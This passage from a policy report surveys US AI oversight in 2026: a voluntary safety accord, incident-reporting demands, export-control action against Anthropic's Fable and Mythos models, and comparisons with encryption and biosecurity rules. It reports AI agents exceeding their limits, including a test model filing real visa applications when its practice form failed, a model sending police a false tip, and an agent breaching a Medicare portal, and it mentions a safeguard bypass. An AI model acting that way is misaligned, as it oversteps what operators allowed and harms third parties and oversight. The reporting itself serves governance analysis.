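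None of these layers requires a company to tell the government about a new model. The auditor and the internal teams report to the board, although the accord could produce better information for a government that asked. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also compared it to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

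### A demand for incident reports

Around the same time, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted real applications for US visas. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and used it. It filed one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

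A day later, the task force declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the task force described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The demand applied to all AI companies, so on paper it covered far more firms than the accord did. The task force did not mention individuals who build or modify models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a further statement in which the task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

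The task force specified no penalty or means of enforcement, and a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. In late November, seven weeks after the demand, Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents, and that existing US requirements came largely from the states.

The demand also came before there was a process for meeting it. On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).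 Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

NIST, the NSA and CISA issued more precise guidance the next day. It defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer suggests that the visa applications seem to fit this definition. The definition excludes cases in which an outsider directs the model through hidden instructions, because the agencies treat these as a different kind of failure.

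The guidance, which is entirely voluntary, also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one. It recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. It also provides channels for companies to share what they learn with the three agencies.

Many of the incidents in 2026 happened during testing, so reports like these can reach the government before a model's release, though they are not advance notice. An official might first hear about an unreleased model this way, but that depends on luck, since a dangerous model that behaves well in testing would produce no report.

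Companies may also take a long time to notice an incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. A rule requiring a report within days of discovery would have changed little, because almost all of the delay came before Anthropic knew. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI, by contrast, waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and then emailed a general public inbox. A firm deadline and a named recipient would have helped in that case.

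### Less liability for companies that report

The October demand gave companies a reason not to report. Failing to report carried no stated penalty, and a candid report could be used against the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that such a report may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a regulator, a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Days after the accord, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had also signalled that it might take action against AI companies over product safety.

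The task force changed its approach at a White House meeting on 12 November, where its officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. They argued that the existing standards for taking action might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information. This account comes from an unnamed official, as relayed by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). Participants also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

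The proposal makes reporting less risky without making it compulsory. Its effect depends on whether agencies follow the advice, and it would not stop states from enforcing their own laws or private parties from suing. Limiting liability also gives companies less reason to prevent incidents, because they can expect lenient treatment afterward. Agencies could reduce this risk by protecting only companies that report promptly and fix the problem.

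### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies again. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

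These commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire its auditor on time and release several models before the auditor reported. Like the accord, the deadlines do not require advance notice of a model or penalise a company that misses them. However, outsiders can check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January.

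### Is the scheme voluntary?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice and that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". It accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. The Commerce Department removed Anthropic's models from public access on 12 June, OpenAI restricted its launch two weeks later at the government's request, and officials then approved the broad release. The Center sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to any developer that might refuse a request.

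The Center is particularly worried about abuse. Because the government does not have to name the trusted partners, it could in theory give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's go ahead. The Center does not claim that either has happened. It thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to set the conditions for using such powers.

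By contrast, the White House fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the order's purpose as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. The order includes a promise to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" and the clause against mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray takes a middle position in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), accepting that the order is voluntary in form but pointing out that it sets up a substantial process for reviewing models before release.

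The clause against licensing protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws, including export controls. The order did not forbid the action against Anthropic, though the Center's description of it as a "stark contradiction" of the order is politically fair. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer who felt pressured to wait could not sue under the clause, though it might have other grounds.

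It is harder to tell whether OpenAI needed permission, since no known law required it to wait for approval. Yet Altman's complaint shows that OpenAI would have preferred an open launch, and it did not release the model widely until officials agreed. OpenAI may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the government for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. In early May, more than a month before the export controls, the leading developers were already cooperating to avoid tougher measures. The Center may therefore overstate how much the action against Anthropic changed, although seeing the government shut down a competitor's models must have made refusal look more dangerous.

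The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the Center's. In June and July 2026, at least one large developer treated a government request much like a licensing requirement. One release does not show that every later model needed approval, and the task force's softer approach in November suggests that officials did not always rely on threats. If a developer refused such a request, released its model on schedule and suffered no reprisal, that would be strong evidence against the Center's view.

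An informal system is in some ways worse for a developer than an open licensing law, which would normally set criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. OpenAI waited only twelve days, but no published rule would have prevented a longer delay. Informal pressure also affects some developers more than others. Officials can call the head of OpenAI before a launch because they know the company and can guess what it is building. They have no such influence over a small laboratory they have never heard of, or over a person who downloads a published model and trains it to hack.

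## Export controls as a duty to ask or tell first

US export law applies to anyone who sends a controlled item abroad, including a person working alone. It usually requires a licence, so the sender has to ask and wait. For published encryption code, the government replaced the licence requirement with an emailed notice, which is the closest US precedent for a simple notice about powerful software. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same law to take two AI models off the market.

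### How export law reaches software and knowledge

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. BIS, the agency that proposed the quarterly compute reports in 2024, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department has separate rules for weapons.

An exporter first looks for the item on BIS's control list, where each entry has a code. Much encryption software falls under 5D002, in which the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the D for software. An E in place of the D stands for "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the code, the destination, the customer and the intended use. Most commercial products need none for most countries. If a licence is needed, the exporter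 applies to BIS and waits while the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application.

Emailing a controlled design abroad counts as an export. The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A company in San Francisco may need a licence to share a design with its Canadian engineer, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States.

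This rule already affects AI safety work. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and Lawfare reports that an AI company may need government authorisation to share certain biological information with them, even in its own offices. Authorisation can take a month or more, which is as long as the whole period of government access under Executive Order 14409.

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular item, customer or use by sending it what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs, and BIS does not publish it. In August 2022, BIS used one to require Nvidia to get a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used these letters fairly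 regularly for chips and chip-making equipment, often before issuing a public rule. Like BIS's 2024 survey of AI companies, the letters cannot reveal a developer that officials do not already know about.

Finally, the regulations do not cover most published software and technology, meaning material made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. As a result of the exemption, a researcher who would need a licence to send an unpublished design to one colleague in China can generally publish it to the world without asking anyone. Encryption code is the main exception.

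### Encryption: from a licence to an email

In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1992 he asked the department whether he needed a licence, and it told him he did. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet, and closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

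Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the licence was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A federal judge in California agreed on both points in 1996. By the end of that year President Clinton had moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce kept the licence requirement, so Bernstein challenged the new rules as well. He won again in 1997, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court upheld the ruling by two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that an application could remain undecided indefinitely, and that an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court.

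The victory did not become a lasting precedent. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, but in January 2000, before the hearing, the Commerce Department rewrote its rules. It stopped requiring a licence for published code but still required a notice. Software companies had also been pressing for change, because foreign competitors were selling encryption that they were not allowed to sell. The case returned to the lower court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government gave assurances about how it would apply the new rules. How far free speech limits notices about AI is a separate question.

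A person about to publish encryption source code gave notice by emailing BIS and the NSA either the internet address where the code would appear or a copy of it. The email had to arrive by the time of publication, but the sender did not have to wait for an answer. If the code moved to a new address, the sender had to email again. Someone who had sent a copy instead of an address also had to send a new copy whenever the encryption changed.

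In its later form, the rule made the email a condition of the exemption for published material, which took code outside the export regulations. Until the author sent the email, the code remained a controlled item, and putting it online could be an unlicensed export. A wilful violation of export law carries up to 20 years in prison. BIS therefore did not need a separate penalty for failing to send the email, though the available penalty was far out of proportion to a forgotten message.

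The duty applied to individuals as well as firms. The regulation addressed "you" and set no minimum for revenue, staff or computing power, so volunteers who wrote free software in their spare time had to send the same email as Microsoft. Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, automated its notices. The 2024 compute rule would have covered almost none of these volunteers.

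The NSA got a list of addresses where it could read new encryption code, much of which it could have found anyway. An author who had never heard of the rule would not have sent anything, and BIS had no obvious way to count such people. The scheme therefore shows that a notice requirement can be easy enough for an individual to meet, but not that the people a government would most like to hear about will comply.

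In March 2021 BIS dropped the email requirement for source code that uses standard cryptography. It kept the requirement for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. This made sense because officials learn little from another program that uses a well-known method, while an unfamiliar method may deserve a look. An AI notification duty could likewise stop applying to abilities that have become common.

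Products whose code is not public follow other routes, some of which involve a wait:

| Activity | What the exporter must do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing source code with standard cryptography | Nothing since March 2021; an email before that | None |
| Publishing source code with non-standard cryptography | Email BIS and the NSA | None |
| Selling an ordinary product with encryption | Classify it and, for many products, list it in a yearly report | None |
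| Selling more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment | Send BIS a classification request with technical details | 30 days |
| Selling that equipment to many foreign governments | Apply for a licence | Until BIS decides |

The 30-day route is a notification duty with a review window. If BIS has not objected after 30 days, the company may start exporting to the customers the exemption covers. BIS can pause the 30 days while it waits for missing information, so a company that sends an incomplete description may wait longer. Unlike the 30 days of access in Executive Order 14409, this window is compulsory and has published instructions, so a small firm can find out what to send and where.

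### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put AI models on the export control list in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, those whose developers had not published the weights. The entry applied to models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to a summary on JD Supra. Biden's 2023 order used almost exactly the same threshold, but the 2025 rule let developers train a model that crossed it without telling BIS, and required a licence only before they sent the weights to another country.

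BIS controlled the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Researchers often publish a model's basic structure, or a competitor can work it out, but producing the weights takes an enormous training run. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without its developer's consent. BIS applied the requirement to every country, including allies, because it saw some risk of theft or diversion wherever a company stored the weights. It also recognised that US companies might need to keep models in foreign data centres to serve customers there. It planned to judge applications by the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security.

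The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* came closest to covering training in a warning for cloud companies. It added a "red flag", a sign that should make an exporter ask questions, for a provider whose computers would help train a 4E091 model for a company headquartered in certain places. A foreign company could train a model on rented American machines and then take the weights out of the country. A US company doing the same training for its own use would not have set off the warning.

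BIS left published weights out of its controls, partly because the regulations generally exempt published material. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a practical reason as well, which is that nobody can contain the spread of weights once a developer publishes them. BIS also judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. These reasons argue against requiring a licence for weights that are already public. They are much weaker arguments against requiring notice before publication, when officials could still test the model and warn those it might endanger. BIS had required such notice for encryption code but did not propose it for weights.

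As a result, a company would have needed a licence to copy a closed model onto its own secure server in Singapore, but could have put the same model online for anyone to download without telling the government.

The control never took practical effect because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". BIS formally removed entry 4E091 only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though many accounts date the repeal to the May 2025 announcement. So when the government decided to act against an AI model in June 2026, its regulations still contained a control on model weights that it had said it would not enforce. It chose to use an "is informed" letter instead.

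### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had worked with government officials to test Fable before the release and had received their approval.

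Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models to foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

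Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), citing a copy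 of the letter, reported that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

The letter did not explain how the models might reach those services. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the two sides' very different accounts of what had happened. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could help make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed the company's response, which he said had destroyed trust. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had turned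 up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, several less capable models could also identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic is an interested party, but it gave specific results and named the models it used, while the government did not publish any evidence that Fable had given attackers something new. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. It is much harder to judge whether Anthropic ignored a reasonable request before the letter arrived.

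More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and what the company had to do to get the controls lifted. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected more broadly that all software has flaws that need patching, so a government that may shut down a model over one flaw may shut down any model at any time.

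### Is using a model an export?

When a customer uses Fable, they send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, but the model's weights stay on the servers. The department's power over customers therefore depended on whether giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it or releasing it to a foreigner.

BIS's past positions suggest that its existing authority does not cover remote access. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote his letter. Harvard Law Review adds that a release has to reveal the controlled technology, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear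 power over remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as closing a gap in BIS's authority over rented computing. A pending bill cannot settle what existing law means, but the House vote suggests that not everyone thought BIS already had this power.

The department could have answered that a user can extract some of a model's knowledge through distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on its answers. But Harvard Law Review compares this to working out source code from a finished program, which is also possible with effort, and the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer explaining how to attack a computer system could itself be controlled "technology". This argument seems more promising, but it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, not every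 conversation a foreigner has with the model.

The choice of section 744.22 was also a problem because the section concerns particular users in particular countries, and a ban on access by a nurse in Canada is hard to fit into it. Mayer Brown does accept that Mythos's reported hacking skills gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

The letter's legal case was stronger for Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom could work directly with the weights. Access to weights probably counts as a release of technology, as Harvard Law Review concedes. But banning those employees was also likely to do the most damage because, as Rozenshtein points out, it could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem.

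Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The challenge came from a customer because Anthropic itself had chosen to comply and negotiate. The government lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed.

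### How the controls ended

Lutnick eased the order in two stages. On 26 June he sent a second letter that let listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable stayed blocked, although it had stronger safeguards. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became publicly available again on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

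In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse harmless requests from programmers more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

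That sequence does not fit well with the reason given in Lutnick's letter. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to misuse Fable would try another bypass if one failed, and Anthropic says nobody can make a model completely resistant to bypasses. If blocking a single technique was enough to lift a worldwide ban, the government's concern was probably narrower than the letter suggested, or officials cared more about how the company would behave in future.

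Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it promised to give officials earlier and wider access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It also promised to let them test the safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and lend them staff and computing power. Anthropic described these promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and there is no public evidence that Lutnick demanded them. The promises have no deadlines or penalties, but the licence dispute still ended with Anthropic promising fuller advance notice than any federal rule required.

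BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the process before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He denied that BIS had acted on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and said the government had assessed the risk itself. Asked how BIS could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

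This is better evidence for the Center for American Progress' claim of licensing in practice than OpenAI's delayed launch, because Kessler ran the agency responsible for the controls and told Congress they were a reason for developers to join a voluntary scheme.

### What export law can tell a government in advance

Unlike the other US arrangements, export law covers individuals and carries serious penalties. The deemed-export rule could also lead to earlier notice. If BIS put the weights of advanced models back on the control list and applied the rule to them, a laboratory might need a licence before its foreign researchers could handle a new model, possibly months before release. BIS would learn from the application that the model existed. But this would depend on whom the laboratory employed. A competitor with an all-American team could build the same model without notifying BIS, and the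 rule would give other companies a reason to keep foreign researchers off their most important projects.

Outside such cases, a developer can train and use a powerful model without exporting anything. Suppose an American trains a model in Ohio to attack hospital computers and uses it only within the United States. The attack is a crime, but the export regulations do not require the developer to tell anyone about the model. Nor do they require a large company to report a model that it trains and uses internally for months with staff who are all citizens or permanent residents. A government that relied on export law alone might not learn of either model until someone sold access to it abroad, and perhaps not even then under BIS's traditional view of remote access.

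Developers can also avoid the duty to notify by publishing a model's weights, because published weights fall outside the regulations and the exception for encryption code does not extend to them. A hobbyist who puts an unusual new cipher online has to email the NSA, but one who downloads an open-weight model, trains it to find software flaws and publishes the result owes no notice, even though that model may be far more useful to an attacker.

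BIS has recently focused more on computing hardware than on models. The November 2026 rule that removed the control on weights also requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents this as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, less than a hundredth of the cluster that Biden's order would have made reportable. For sales to five other countries, including Singapore and Brazil, exporters can avoid a new licence requirement if the customer's headquarters are in the United States, but they must report the transaction.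 BIS may therefore learn where some large foreign clusters are, but not what anyone is training on them.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could add a public entry to the control list specifying which technical features of models concern it. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, which Anthropic could not have known on 9 June. A public entry would be fairer than a private letter, but it would still apply only when a model crossed a border or reached a foreigner, and a model can be dangerous well before then.

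## Dual-use biological research: notice as a condition of public money

Some US rules for biologists apply while an experiment is still a proposal, much earlier than export controls do. Most of these rules are conditions of federal research funding, so a scientist who accepts a grant must tell the government about certain work.

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. US policy has concentrated on a subset, called dual-use research of concern, whose results could be directly misused to threaten public health, agriculture or national security.

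Biology is the usual comparison for AI because the hazard can arise during the work. In 2012 two teams published experiments in which they altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. The results suggested which mutations to watch for in nature. But the altered viruses existed before either team published anything, and an accident or a theft could have released one. In a 2014 accident, government scientists sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they had killed them. A duty to notify at publication would have come too late for the flu experiments, just as a duty to notify at release comes too late for an AI model already in internal use.

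### From the researcher to the funder

The US Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) told federal agencies to look through the research they conducted or paid for. It listed 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, anthrax and the smallpox virus, and seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily or defeating a vaccine against it. A project needed review if it involved a listed agent and "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" a listed effect. This covered unexpected effects as well as those researchers intended or should have foreseen.

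The US Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) added a review inside the institution, on the grounds that institutions know their own research best. It took effect in September 2015. A researcher working with a listed agent had to refer the project to a committee at the institution, which decided whether it could have a listed effect and whether it met the definition of dual-use research of concern. The institution then had 30 days to tell the funding agency. If the project met the definition, the institution had 90 days to send the agency a draft plan to reduce the risks, and the agency had 60 days to settle the final version.

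Such a plan could change the experiment, add security, test whether existing drugs worked against the altered agent, or settle how and when to publish. If that was not enough, the agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of their paper, or it could classify the work or withdraw the money. The 2014 policy stressed that a designation did not normally mean the work should stop.

The government did not need a new law because it was paying for the research and could set terms. It therefore avoided the kind of legal dispute caused by Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to require AI reports. A US institution that received federal money for any life science research had to review all its work on the 15 agents, including work that others paid for. A university with a single federal cancer grant would have had to review company-funded anthrax research in its laboratories. An institution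 without federal life science money had no such duty, though the policy "strongly encouraged" it to set up similar reviews.

After the bird flu experiments, the government also scrutinized research that could start a pandemic more closely. In 2014 it paused funding for some work on influenza and two groups of coronaviruses. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced an extra review for proposals that its agencies "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The term meant a microbe that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful, and that was likely to spread widely and cause serious disease. A department-level group weighed the risks and benefits, but the funding agency did not have to follow its advice.

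### Two categories, then an executive order

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined these policies in the *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*. Category 1 largely continued the older dual-use rules. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy* explains that a researcher who expected a listed outcome from a listed agent had to include a notice in the funding proposal, and the agency would decide whether the work belonged in Category 1. Category 2 covered pathogens that researchers could modify into ones likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease, according to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*.

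Because the notice was in the proposal, the government learned of the work before paying for it. Under the 2014 policy, the 30 days ran from the committee's review, which could happen after a project had begun.

The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also covered "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen dangerous new properties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it called for an immediate end to federal funding of such research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and for a suspension of such federally funded work in the United States until a new policy was ready.

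The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, suspended projects in June 2025. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics quoted there object that tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

### The policy of July 2026

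The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents. It covers work on any biological agent if the work could lead to one of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes closely follow the seven effects of 2012. The policy calls such work dangerous gain-of-function research, and federal agencies may not fund it. If a project might meet the definition, an independent board must review it first.

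Before applying for money, researchers must state in writing whether their project meets either definition, and an official at the institution must certify the application. The board should finish its review within 90 days where practicable. If the board misses the deadline, the researcher still cannot begin, because the agency has not yet awarded the money. For federally funded work, the review resembles a licence more than a notification duty.

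The policy also requires notice once work is under way. If a researcher finds that federally funded work may be dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Institutions that receive federal life science money must also report relevant work paid for by others, but only once a year, and the report does not have to come before the experiment. The government could therefore hear about a worrying result from a federal project within a day but wait almost a year to hear about the same result from a company's project at the same institution.

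An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and any new life science funding for up to five years. Grant terms must also make compliance material to payment, so an institution that lies can be sued for defrauding the government. The board may check up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is not covered. If it picks them at random, a false statement has at most a one in four chance of being checked in a given year.

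Research without federal money remains largely outside the policy. Institutions that receive none are again "strongly encouraged" to set up their own reviews, with a warning that failure to do so may affect future funding and contracts, which matters only to those that hope for federal money later. The 2025 order asked for a strategy on privately funded research, but the policy leaves the question to a working group and acknowledges that stopping all such research would need a new law. A Senate bill would not close the gap. *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, describes the bill as creating a board to approve federal funding. The bill passed its committee by 11 votes to 2 and was waiting for a vote of the full Senate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*.

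Biological AI models are mostly outside the policy too. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. Biden's AI order, which set a separate threshold for biological models, would have required notice before that point.

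Without a list, the policy can cover a newly discovered pathogen, but researchers have a harder time telling whether it applies to them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported stricter oversight, told the publication whose article 虎嗅网 reposted that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warned that the policy's broad categories could hamper the response to future outbreaks. The policy gave agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

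### Rules that apply whoever pays

The federal select agent rules require anyone in the United States who possesses, uses or transfers a listed dangerous pathogen or toxin to register, with limited exemptions. HHS and the Department of Agriculture jointly administer the rules. They began in 1996 as a control on transfers, which is roughly what export controls on AI still are. Congress extended the select agent rules to possession in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001.

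A laboratory must register before holding a listed agent. It must identify the rooms, the agents and the work, and prepare safety and security plans for inspectors to review. Its staff must pass background checks. Certain "restricted experiments" need separate approval in advance, such as deliberately making a listed agent resistant to a drug that doctors need to control it. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without the required registration carries up to five years in prison. These rules amount to a licensing system, and they apply to private companies as well as universities.

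However, the rules depend on an up-to-date list. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that officials kept the virus that causes COVID-19 off the list because adding it would have burdened the laboratories testing patients and developing treatments. The law allowed emergency exemptions, but for no more than 60 days, and the pandemic had lasted more than two years.

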